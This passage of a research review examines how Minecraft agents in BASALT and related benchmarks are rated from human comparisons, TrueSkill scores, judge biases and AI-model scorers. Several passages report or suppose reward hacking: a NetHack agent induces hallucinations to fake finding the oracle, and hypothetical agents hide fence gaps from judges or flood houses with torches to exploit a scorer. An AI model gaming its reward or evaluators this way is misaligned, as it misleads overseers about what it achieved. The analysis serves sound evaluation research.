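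Mistakes are also easier to find when the correct answers are known. One reward model, which worked from randomly chosen features of the picture, agreed with only about 20 percent of the comparisons for the right pad, while guessing would have given 50 percent. It had probably learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84 percent of the successful runs to that pad began. A reward model built on the agent's own network agreed with more than 90 percent with only about 100 comparisons. If people had made the comparisons, the researchers would have found it harder to tell a faulty reward model from inconsistent judges.

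A program that can rank two attempts can usually reward the agent directly, so the task did not need feedback. The experiment therefore shows that a method can recover a goal from comparisons, but not that people could communicate a goal nobody knows how to program.

People's preferences also differ from a reward function's scores. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, five volunteers compared animations of robot behaviour. The screen showed each clip's true reward to help with close cases, but in some kinds of comparison most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

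People also differ from one another. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to choose the most informative comparisons. The method is designed for a single judge, and the main experiments use only simulated answers. According to the paper, answers from crowdworkers may mix several sets of preferences, which the algorithms it tested may struggle to capture.

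Researchers can make simulated feedback more realistic. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who value different aspects of a robot's movement, and adds errors to their answers. This is a better test than a simulated judge who is always right and never changes. But random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a shared dislike of clumsy movement does not, and a simulation includes such a dislike only if a programmer thought to add it.

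A known goal can also be programmed incorrectly. In one NetHack task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both Llama 2's preferences and the task's programmed reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time. No earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate, and then to wait near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle. The program counted this as success, though a person watching the video probably would not have.

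When the researchers required the agent to be free of hallucinations, it still found the oracle, but less often. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also led the agent to go down and look for the real oracle.

### Preferences inferred from demonstrations in Minecraft

The tree-chopping study *DIP-RL* produced its comparisons without human judges or the known reward, by always ranking demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour. The agent could collect up to four logs, and the study used the game's log count only to score the result.

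The researchers made control much easier than in BASALT. The agent always started in the same place and had 25 demonstrations. It could use only the actions relevant to chopping trees, which cut the possible combinations of buttons and camera movements from about a million to 216.

Over 800,000 steps of training, the DIP-RL agent collected on average about two and a half times as many logs as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. But the ordinary agent had no demonstrations to learn from, so its lower score doesn't show that the inferred preferences helped. SQIL, a simpler method that gives demonstrated steps a reward of 1 and the agent's own steps a reward of 0, collected 13.8 percent more logs on average than DIP-RL.

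The researchers could have isolated the effect of the preferences by keeping the demonstrations in the training data and replacing the learned reward with a constant. Without that comparison, the study cannot rule out that the demonstrations and an easy setting accounted for most of the agent's success. The assumption behind the preferences also becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Even once the agent chops trees as well as a person, the reward model still learns to give its behaviour a lower score.

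### SIMA 2 in commercial games

Later agents use several kinds of human information at once, which makes the effect of each harder to isolate. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that takes the game's screen image as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data came from people playing the games, often while another person told them what to do. It then practised tasks that people had suggested and programs could check.

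The agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it had trained on. Without this training, the same kind of Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks, and a larger one on 7.0 percent, so training on the games mattered a great deal. But the agent learned from the recordings both how to use the controls and what instructions mean, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

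Some of the tests make accidental success less likely. The message that signals completion has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in some tasks the agent fails if it does too much afterwards. An agent that wanders through the right place without recognising it would therefore often fail, though it could pass the simplified cave test that Malato and colleagues used.

Human comparisons had a smaller role in an experiment on ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. Another Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers adjusted that model's instructions until its scores agreed with people's choices on a small set of pairs of attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. It initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually scored above 50 on all of them.

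The same model scored both the training and the results, so the agent may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. A test in ASKA is better evidence. People gave instructions to an agent trained this way, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. But *SIMA 2* reports no results for an agent trained without the human comparisons, so their contribution is unknown.

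### What the successful agents had in common

Feedback can only reinforce behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. The successful agents either behaved well often enough at the start or received rewards for small steps that they could take by chance.

| Study | Ability before the feedback | Typical task | When rewards arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson and colleagues | Followed many instructions | About a minute and a half per instruction | At each step, learned from about 14 marks per episode |
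| Jelley and colleagues | Reached a pad in 89 percent of episodes | A ten-second run | At the end of each attempt |
| Klissarov and colleagues | None | Thousands of turns | At new or uncommon messages |
| *DIP-RL* | None, but had 25 demonstrations | Collecting up to four logs | At each step |
| *SIMA 2*, in ASKA | Succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks | Short instructions | At the end of each attempt |

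An agent can start with no ability, as the NetHack agent did. But a single key press in NetHack can open a door or hit a monster, and the game often describes the result immediately. In Minecraft, collecting even one log takes a long run of identical actions, and a player can spend minutes building an animal pen before there is enough of it to judge. The BASALT teams that used comparisons had neither frequent successes nor frequent rewards.

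The successful tasks were also easier to define than BASALT's. Reaching a pad, collecting a log or bringing someone a toy usually has a clear result. Sparing the pet is closer to the restrictions in BASALT's instructions, but none of these experiments required agents to make a beautiful waterfall or a house that suits its village, as BASALT does.

A closer test of learning from human feedback would start with a Minecraft agent that already finishes an animal pen in perhaps a third of its attempts. Researchers could train one copy on comparisons from people who want the pen close to a house, and another on comparisons from people who want it far away. If the two copies built in different places, neither the fences in the inventory nor extra practice could explain the difference.

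## Ranking agents by human comparison when most of them fail

BASALT's organisers ranked agents by asking people to compare videos of them. When nearly all the agents fail, judges often have no reason to prefer either video, so ranking the agents takes many more comparisons than when some succeed.

### From videos to a score

Both competitions used much the same procedure. Milani and colleagues document the 2022 version in BEDD:

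1. The organisers run every agent in the same test worlds, which they have held back from training, and record videos.
2. A judge opens the evaluation page, which picks one of the four tasks at random. The software chooses two agents and one world, and shows the two videos with the task description.
3. The judge answers some specific questions, says whether the left or right player did better overall or calls a draw, and justifies the choice in at least 100 characters.
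4. A rating system called TrueSkill updates the two agents' ratings for that task.
5. The software picks the next pair, aiming to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.
6. Once the ranking is reasonably stable, the organisers put the four tasks' ratings on a common scale and average them.

Using the same world for both videos keeps the comparison fair, since a cave may be nearby in one world and far away in another. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons to reach a stable ranking in 2021.

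### How TrueSkill turns choices into ratings

Microsoft Research developed TrueSkill to match players on the Xbox Live gaming service. For each player, the system keeps a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the player's skill, and an uncertainty σ. A player's performance in any one game varies around their skill by a typical amount β. The player who performs better wins, unless the two performances are within a set margin of each other, which counts as a draw.

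After a win, the means change as follows:

winner's μ rises by (winner's σ² / c) × v

loser's μ falls by (loser's σ² / c) × v

where c = √(2β² + winner's σ² + loser's σ²)

The factor v measures how surprising the result is. It is close to 0 if a clear favourite wins, about 0.8 if the players had equal means and draws are impossible, and larger after an upset.

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) gives the settings used on Xbox Live, where a new player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3, and β is about 4.2. If one new player beats another, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and the uncertainty of both drops to 7.2. If a new player beats an established one with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the new player gains 5.4 points and the established player loses less than 0.1.

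A draw pulls the two means together, or leaves them unchanged if they are already equal. Microsoft Research says that the uncertainty does not fall when the means are equal, but by the original equations this is roughly true only if the draw margin is very wide. With a narrower margin, a draw is evidence that the two players are close in skill, though never about which of them is better.

### TrueSkill or Elo

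The best-known alternative is Elo, the system used in chess, which keeps a single number for each player and transfers points from the loser to the winner. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill because it can handle comparisons of more than two agents, measures how uncertain each rating is, and adjusts quickly to new agents without disturbing the ratings of established ones. BASALT's judges compared only two agents at a time, so the first advantage went unused. The software used the uncertainty to help choose pairs, and the organisers used it to decide when they could stop.

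TrueSkill's advantage in accuracy is less clear. When Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on one-on-one games of Halo 2, Elo predicted the wrong order 33.2 percent of the time and TrueSkill 32.4 percent. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a bigger gap on websites where people compare the answers of two chatbots, with Elo's predictions typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate than those of three other systems, including TrueSkill. But *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found Elo consistently reliable for ranking agents from limited data, although a newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did significantly better on Atari results.

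Differences in how researchers apply Elo may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues updated the ratings after each comparison, while one of the versions Lanctot and colleagues tested fits the ratings to all the results at once. The second method would suit BASALT, because a submitted agent does not improve between matches as a human player might. But no rating system can recover information that is missing from the judges' answers.

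### When both agents fail

In 2021, judges called a draw in 80 percent of comparisons, so a thousand comparisons produced only about 200 decisions. That year's leaderboard had 55 possible pairs of agents, each compared on four tasks, so there was less than one decision per pair on each task on average.

The draw rate was much lower in 2022, as Milani and colleagues report in their retrospective:

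| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Draw rate | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 27.8% | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 30.8% | 472 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44.2% | 510 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 43.8% | 411 |

The organisers collected extra answers on the pen and house tasks because so many were draws. Even so, the house ranking is based on fewer decisions than any other task's ranking.

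The agents had probably become easier to tell apart, since they could now all move around competently. But Milani and colleagues caution that the source of judges had changed too, from a small group of contractors to an online marketplace. The 2022 comparisons also included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, and judges presumably found these easier to separate from the rest.

The choice of pairs can also raise the draw rate. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the most informative match is the one whose result is hardest to predict, which in most games means a match between equals. Two agents that never finish a pen are also equals, but their result is easy to predict. If the software keeps pairing agents with close ratings, it may collect a long series of draws.

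A draw between two failures doesn't mean the agents are equally good. Suppose agent A builds a proper pen in 5 percent of episodes and agent B in 10 percent, and judges call a draw whenever both fail or both succeed. They will call a draw in about 86 percent of comparisons. B wins about two-thirds of the rest, but it would take about 420 comparisons to detect B's advantage reliably, even though B succeeds twice as often.

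Tang and colleagues found that draws are also weak evidence that two chatbots are equally able. Between 30 and 40 percent of their comparisons were draws. Draws were more common for very easy questions, which almost any chatbot can answer, but hardly more common between chatbots with similar ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions more accurate, by a relative 3.0 percent for Elo and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. Draws in BASALT may also reflect the task more than the agents, though there the reason is that the tasks are so hard that both agents fail. Researchers could check this with BEDD's published answers by leaving out the draws and testing whether the ratings predict the other answers better.

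Some judges picked a winner even when both players failed, which lowers the draw rate but can reward better control. One judge in BEDD preferred a player that had not finished the waterfall task because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around".

### The price of a reliable comparison

Suppose judges prefer agent A in 60 percent of the comparisons they decide. The number of decided comparisons needed to show that A is better is approximately

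n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is A's share of the decided comparisons. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the same error risks as the earlier formula for comparing success rates. With p = 0.6, n is about 194. To get the total number of comparisons, divide by the share that judges decide.

BEDD gives the cost. Its 3,049 usable answers took 273 hours of judging and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 each.

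| Draw rate | Comparisons needed | Approximate cost | Judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (2021) | 970 | $4,700 | 87 hours |
| 44% (animal pen, 2022) | 348 | $1,700 | 31 hours |
| 28% (cave, 2022) | 269 | $1,300 | 24 hours |

These figures are for one pair of agents on one task. Larger differences take far fewer comparisons to detect. If judges prefer A in 75 percent of decided comparisons, 29 decided comparisons are enough, which means about 145 in total, including draws, at the 2021 draw rate.

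Each answer could cost less. The organisers expected an answer to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, but judges needed only about five minutes and so earned nearly $44 an hour. At the intended $15 an hour, an answer would cost about $1.30, so 970 answers would cost about $1,250. The average cost per answer was higher than $3.75 partly because of bonuses, and probably also because the organisers paid for some of the 417 answers they discarded as low quality.

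No pair of agents in BASALT was likely to get close to 194 decisions. The 17 agents in BEDD form 136 pairs, so judges compared the average pair only five or six times on each task. TrueSkill makes up for this by using indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's rating will be higher than C's even if nobody has compared the two directly. This works if skill at a task is a single quantity, but it is less reliable if A builds better fences, C is better with animals, and judges disagree about which matters more.

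Hiring more judges also does not reduce the error that comes from testing in only a few worlds. Suppose agent A does better than agent B in 60 percent of all possible worlds, each agent has one video per world, and the judges never make a mistake. In a test with ten worlds, there is still a 17 percent chance that B does better in most of them and a 20 percent chance of a tie. Extra judges would only make the organisers more confident about which video is better in each of those ten pairs.

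The retrospective gives ten worlds per task in 2022, and BEDD lists 11 for future tests. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which reprints part of the 2022 leaderboard, gives 20 per agent. Even with 20 worlds, A would fail to come out ahead 24 percent of the time. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on judging videos from new worlds than on more opinions about the same ones.

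### Combining the four tasks

Ratings can be much more spread out on one task than on another, so a simple average would give some tasks more influence. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to correct for this with standard scores:

(x − μ) / σ

Here x is an agent's TrueSkill mean on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x across all agents. They are different from the μ and σ that TrueSkill estimates for each agent.

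This formula goes wrong when all the agents perform about equally badly. If their ratings differ only by chance, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns noise into large differences in the final score. The organisers therefore changed the formula to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

so that they never divided by less than 1. The change decided who won in 2021. The last column below recalculates the averages with the original formula, from the scores that Shah and colleagues published.

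| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Official average | Average with original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.29 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.57 |

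With the original formula, Obsidian would have won and KAIROS would have come fourth, mostly because of the house task. Every agent on the leaderboard scored between −0.12 and 0.18 on that task, a range of 0.30 TrueSkill points, while the uncertainty of a single agent's rating was typically about 0.7. The original formula would have turned mina's 0.18 into 1.98, adding half a point to the team's average for what was probably luck.

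The revised formula was therefore an improvement, but it also let one task decide the winner. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task but averaged −0.05 on the other three, where Obsidian averaged 0.74. KAIROS's lead on the waterfall was probably real, given its size, and a competition can reasonably reward a team for doing one thing extremely well. But the organisers counted all four tasks to encourage general methods, and by that standard Obsidian has the better claim to first place.

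The minimum of 1 is also somewhat arbitrary because, as Microsoft Research explains, TrueSkill ratings can be multiplied to fit any scale. If new agents started with an uncertainty of 1 instead of 8.3, the same ratings would be about eight times closer together, and the minimum would apply to every task. Basing the minimum on the typical uncertainty of a rating would avoid this problem.

### How far to trust the order

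Shah and colleagues say that a rerun could have put the top three teams in a different order. A rough calculation supports this. If each rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the average over four tasks has an uncertainty of about 0.35, and the difference between two averages about 0.5. KAIROS led Obsidian by 0.06 and NotYourRL by 0.12. NotYourRL's lead over mina was 0.50, about as big as the uncertainty, although Shah and colleagues describe the gap between the top three and everyone else as large.

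The public leaderboard, which teams could consult during the competition, was much less reliable. According to AIcrowd, its comparisons came from site visitors and participants, who were offered a $500 lottery as an incentive. Paid contractors made separate comparisons for the final ranking, and participants could not take part. The two rankings were completely different, so a team that used the public one to choose between two versions of its agent could easily have submitted the worse version. Shah and colleagues recommend that future organisers make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

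Accurate judging takes time as well as money. The proposal by Shah and colleagues allowed two weeks and about $100 per submission for the final judging. The organisers finished judging only about a week before the conference workshop, and afterwards recommended leaving at least three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

Even an accurate score only shows how an agent did relative to the others in the comparison. The cloning baseline scored −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, although the 2022 version was built on VPT and was probably much more capable. Its competitors had improved too, and the 2022 comparison also included two human experts who scored far above the rest. For the same reason, GoUp's winning score of 0.73 in 2022 can't be compared with KAIROS's 0.67 the year before.

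### BEDD as a fixed leaderboard

BEDD lets researchers compare agents from different years by keeping the old competitors available. Milani and colleagues published the judges' answers and the videos of 17 agents: the top 13 teams of 2022, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two human experts. They also published the numbers that generate the test worlds and the software for collecting judgements. A researcher with a new agent can run it in the same worlds and ask judges to compare the new videos with the stored ones.

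In 2022, the average agent took part in about 360 comparisons across the four tasks. Collecting that many for one new agent would cost about $1,750 at the 2022 price, compared with $14,849 for the full set of comparisons.

Researchers could also choose the comparisons more carefully. Lanctot and colleagues tested algorithms that choose both the agents and the task for each comparison, using artificial data and the scores of Atari agents. Choosing tasks that represented the different rankings in proportion helped when tasks ranked the agents very differently from the overall order. BASALT's tasks may differ in this way, since each of the top three teams in 2021 did best on a different task.

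The human experts and the random agent give the scores fixed reference points. A new agent that scores higher than GoUp may still lose to both human experts almost every time, and a ranking of programs alone would not show this. But the gap between the programs and the people is hard to measure. In an example from Microsoft Research, the winner of an eight-player game keeps a higher uncertainty than the players in the middle, because nobody has beaten the winner and the results set no upper limit on that player's skill. Similarly, if people always beat the programs, comparisons cannot measure how much better the people are, so GoUp's position on a scale from the random agent to the human experts should not be read as a percentage of human ability.

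Reusing stored answers also requires new judges to behave like the old ones. If the new judges call more draws, the new agent's rating will move towards those of its opponents for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Researchers could test for this by asking the new judges to repeat a sample of the old comparisons. They must also avoid tuning their agents on the test worlds, which are now public. Milani and colleagues warn that researchers may overfit to the four tasks themselves, which would give a false impression of progress.

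BEDD also contains judgments of each player on its own. Judges said whether the player had entered a cave or created a waterfall, and answered six such questions about the animal pen, including whether animals could escape and whether it had a gate. Milani and colleagues argue against rating agents only in isolation, because it is hard to score partial success consistently. But these yes-or-no answers would complement the rankings well. If an agent enclosed a pen in three worlds out of ten, researchers could compare that with next year's result without any rating system. The answers can also distinguish between two agents whose pens were both failures overall.

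## Biases brought in by judges, demonstrators and automatic scorers

BASALT has no programmed score, so an agent cannot exploit one as the boat in CoastRunners did. Its results still depend on the tastes and mistakes of the people who judged the videos and recorded the demonstrations, and on the organisers' choice of tasks. Some later Minecraft benchmarks replace the judges with AI models, which have their own biases.

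### Who the judges were

The judges in 2022 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Milani and colleagues required them to have more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99 percent. Applicants also took a Minecraft quiz, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. The pass mark was 65 percent, while random ticking would get about half the boxes right. The organisers checked the written reasons by hand and removed 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 usable answers from 65 people.

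This screening selects people who are reliable at online piecework and know the basics of the game, but it doesn't test whether they can judge a building or a view. Having to justify each choice may also lead judges to give more weight to faults that are easy to name, such as a missing door, than to a vague impression that a house looks wrong. Asking for written reasons is probably still worthwhile, since the organisers found that they helped a great deal in spotting bad answers.

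About ten judges gave more than 100 answers each, so together they supplied at least a third of the data. The most active judge supplied a tenth. Milani and colleagues collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether judges of different ages or from different countries prefer different agents. The organisers could still test whether the ranking changes when they leave out each of the busiest judges in turn.

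### What the judges saw and answered

Judges see only what the agent's camera shows. The house task requires the agent to turn around so that the walls and roof come into view. The pen task has no such requirement, so a judge may have to guess whether the far side of the fence has a gap.

Judges could also watch example videos of good play, with explanations. The examples should make judges more consistent, but judges may also pick up the organisers' taste from them. A judge who has just seen one kind of waterfall might mark down a good one of another kind.

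The questions on the form may have had a similar effect. The organisers told judges that the detailed questions might help them decide which player was better overall. These included which player seemed more human-like (on every task) and which moved more efficiently (on the cave and waterfall tasks). The task descriptions mention neither quality. The form could therefore lead judges to mark down an agent for jerky, robotic movements even if it builds a perfect pen, as the description requires. One judge complained that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". Giving half the judges a form without these questions would show whether the questions affect the overall choice.

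The answers also suggest that judges cared more about whether there was a waterfall at all than about how beautiful it was. GoUp chose poor locations for its waterfalls and photographed them badly, but it still finished far ahead of every other program on the task. This preference is reasonable when most rivals have no waterfall. If more agents learn to pour the water, the same judges may start to reward something else.

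An agent that does nothing gets a perfect mark on the question about harm to the village. The organisers closed similar loopholes in other questions on the form, but not this one. If neither player made a waterfall, judges had to call a draw on its location, and an empty pen counted as failing the question about keeping only one kind of animal. Counting harm only when an agent has built something would excuse an agent that wrecks the village and builds nothing. It would be better to report how often each agent built without harm, built with harm, did harm without building, and did neither.

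### Whether entrants should aim at the judges

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues accept that judges may overlook things the organisers care about or give weight to things that hardly matter. They don't see this as a major problem for the competition, because entrants should aim for what the judges will reward, whatever the organisers think. They add that in real applications it would also be important for the judgments to reflect real-world value.

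This is a defensible rule for a contest, since the same judges assess everyone. But it depends on entrants being able to find out what the judges reward. They were supposed to learn this from the public leaderboard, but it was a poor guide in 2021.

The rule also suits some parts of the tasks better than others. A waterfall is beautiful only if people find it so, which makes the judges' opinion close to the real goal. But whether animals can escape from a pen is a matter of fact, which judges can get wrong. An agent that hides the gap in its fence from the camera would satisfy the judges but fail the task. Researchers could measure how often this happens by comparing the judges' answers with the simulator's record of where the fences are.

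The concession about real applications matters more now that the judgments have a use outside the competition. Researchers can use BEDD to argue that one method is better than another at learning what people want. Milani and colleagues also hope that others will train reward models on it. If judges favoured smooth movement, those models would learn to reward it, and any agent trained on them would learn to favour it.

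### What the demonstrations teach

Twenty paid contractors and three members of the BASALT team recorded the demonstrations. The job advertisement did not require Minecraft experience, but people without it dropped out. The recordings therefore show how experienced players work, with a speed and confidence that a clumsier agent may not be able to copy.

BEDD reports that 95 percent of the demonstrations were successful, meaning only that the player ended the episode by hand rather than dying or running out of time. A pen with a gap in the fence would count as a success, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people do the tasks. Having judges answer the form's yes-or-no questions about a sample of demonstrations would give a better estimate.

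The definition leads to errors in both directions. One cave episode counts as a success although it ended in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick. Another 67 count as failures although the player found a cave, explored it, came out and went looking for more.

Milani and colleagues believe that such oddities make up less than 1 percent of the dataset and would not influence training. That may be too optimistic for the 67 cave episodes. Most demonstrators stop soon after entering a cave, so the recordings contain little footage from inside one. Suppose they stop after two seconds on average, while this player spends a minute of each episode inside the cave. The 67 episodes are 1.2 percent of all cave episodes, but they would supply about 28 percent of the footage from inside caves. An agent trained to copy the recordings could then learn to keep walking when it should stop.

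Several waterfall episodes are similarly flawed because the player finishes the waterfall and stares at it until time runs out. This teaches an agent to stand still when it should take the picture. Using only the episodes that a player ended by hand removes both problems, but not the misclick.

In 2022, pressing the Escape key ended an agent's episode. Players also press Escape to close the inventory, so an agent that has learned to do the same could end its attempt halfway through building a house.

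Differences in how the demonstration videos were compressed could also mislead a learning algorithm. About 88 percent of the files use one compression format and most of the rest use another, probably because the contractors' computers differed. A neural network might detect this difference even though people can't see it. This is a particular risk for GAIL, whose discriminator could tell demonstrations from the agent's own play by detecting compression, without learning anything about caves or fences.

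The two human experts on the leaderboard helped write the BEDD paper, so they knew the purpose of the tasks and probably what judges would look for. Their scores may overstate how well an ordinary player would do from the task description alone. A few recruited players who had seen only the description would be a fairer comparison.

### Models that score videos

Human judging is slow and expensive, so Milani and colleagues propose automatic evaluation as an addition to it, for quick feedback during development. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, built such a system for 3,452 short Minecraft tasks. It works in two stages:

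1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, reads the task and writes criteria for six qualities: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity.
2. The model receives every 30th frame of the video together with the criteria. For each quality, it cites evidence from the frames and chooses one of five marks from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent).

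At 20 frames a second, the model receives one frame in 30, or one every 1.5 seconds. It will usually detect a finished wall but could miss a single blow to a villager.

To test the system, 20 expert players compared pairs of videos, and the model's choice was the video it had rated higher. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent agreement with the players, measured as an F1 score, which combines how often the predicted winners are right with how many of the true winners the method finds, averaged over the six qualities. For progress, the quality closest to success, the score was 84. It also varied with the type of task, from 100 on exploration and 85 on building to 62 on crafting, where small details matter.

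The test used only the 236 pairs in which a player had preferred one video. It left out ties and pairs in which both videos were bad, which are common in BASALT. *BrowserArena* (2025) kept ties in a small test of agents that use websites, where GPT-4o agreed with people on 68 percent of comparisons. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare the results directly, but choosing between two clearly different videos is easier than judging pairs that may be tied.

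The players also marked single videos. Their marks correlated with the model's at 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two players' marks for the same video correlated at 0.83 for progress and 0.69 for creativity. So the model came fairly close to the level of agreement between people, who agreed less about creativity than about progress. The model was about eight times cheaper than human marking and nearly five times faster.

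GPT-4o is now an old model, but the choice of scoring model still matters. *PlaySuite* (2026) had six people rate progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Two people's ratings were within one level of each other 93 percent of the time. One model was within one level of the human ratings 90 percent of the time, and another only 77 percent.

Repeating the evaluation does not reveal this kind of bias. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which tests AI-built games, GPT-5.5 gave similar scores each time it judged the same recording. But it scored the games slightly higher than people did overall, and people were stricter about artwork and depth of content. Training a model to agree more closely with people would not fully solve the problem, because human judges are biased too and the model would inherit their biases (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, 2026).

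### Scores from the game's own records

A scorer can avoid some visual mistakes by reading the game's state. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 requests that experienced players had made to an AI companion, such as fetching a pickaxe or building a sand pyramid. The agent splits each request into smaller steps. After each step, a validator compares the agent's position and inventory before and after, checks nearby blocks and recent chat messages, and gives a pass or fail with a short reason. With GPT-4o as the agent, 71 of 216 steps failed.

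The paper calls the checks "machine-checkable", but the validator in its appendix is a prompted AI model, which also reports its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper does not compare the validator's verdicts with those of human judges.

The agent's inventory shows whether it has collected 20 oak logs. Other steps are harder to check, such as selecting a suitable location for the pyramid, because no list of blocks defines "suitable". The agent's planner also writes the success criterion for each step, so if the planner misunderstands the request, the agent can pass every check and still build the wrong thing. Because every verdict is a pass or a fail, a house that lacks only its roof may score no better than an empty field, a limitation that Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge.

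Programs that run a game can be much better at checking definite facts about it than a model that watches a video. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared both methods on 1,200 statements about AI-built games that people had labelled true or false. The programs reached 92.6 percent balanced accuracy, which gives true and false statements equal weight, while the model reached about 78.4 percent. In BASALT, a program could check whether a pen is closed, and people could judge whether it looks right.

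### When the tests pass and players disagree

Even accurate checks can miss what people care about. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI systems that build 3D browser games from written descriptions. Functional tests scored the games on rules such as the damage an attack does, but ignored the screen. A model judged recordings of the games, and people played two games for the same task and voted for the better one. The last column below gives the estimated chance, in percent, that players would prefer a system's game to an average opponent's.

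| System | Functional tests | Visual presentation (model) | Playability (model) | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 were almost tied on the functional tests, but people preferred GPT-6 Astra's games more than twice as often. The model judge's scores reflected part of this difference, but they put Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3 on both measures, while players put it below. Bai and colleagues note that the model was given short, silent clips of key moments, whereas people played whole sessions. The paper gives no vote counts or margins of error for the human preferences, so the order of the bottom two is less certain than the large gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

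Differences in debugging, recorded in the development logs, may explain that gap. Kimi K3 spent 63.5 percent of its debugging on type checks and isolated tests, which never display the game, while GPT-6 Astra spent nearly 90 percent on full builds and live checks in a browser. This explanation is tentative because the study covers only four systems and Kimi K3 ran in different supporting software from the two GPT models.

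BASALT's judges see more than the model did because they watch whole attempts, but they never enter the world. Someone who could walk through a finished house might notice a blocked door or a dark room that the agent's tour missed.

In a side experiment relevant to BASALT's use of paired comparisons, the researchers repainted a game's scenery in one flat colour. When the model rated recordings one at a time, it mentioned the flat colours but gave the same mark as before. The change was easy to spot when the two versions were side by side, but the repainting then also lowered the game's marks for controls and clarity, which it had not affected. If people react in the same way, an agent that builds an ugly house in BASALT could lose marks for its choice of location.

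### The dilemma of a good automatic scorer

A program that could reliably score village houses could also serve as the reward for building them. The task would then no longer need human feedback, which would make it less suitable for testing how agents learn from people. If the program is unreliable, the task still needs feedback, but researchers cannot trust the program's scores to rank the agents.

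In 2021, Shah and colleagues expected that any alternative to human evaluation would probably need a formal specification of the task. Models such as GPT-4o need only a description in words, so the dilemma is now a practical one. The *MCU* software already lets researchers use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A scorer may, however, be good enough to rank agents and still be a poor reward. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested models as judges of videos that AI agents had made by writing code. The combined scores of three panels of models ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.98), but on single pairs of videos the panels agreed with people only about 70 to 73 percent of the time.

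Both results can be true because mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose people always prefer system A to system B, and a model matches their choice 73 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. Over 25 pairs, the model will rate A higher in most of them about 99 percent of the time. But training an agent on the model's scores removes the independence, because the agent repeats whatever earns a high score. If the model overrates houses with many torches, the agent will learn to cover its walls with them, and more episodes will make the problem worse.

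The same study also found that when people called both videos in a pair bad, the models gave those videos the same average score as other videos. In Minecraft, a scorer with this weakness could rank one unfinished animal pen above another without its scores showing that neither pen would hold a cow.

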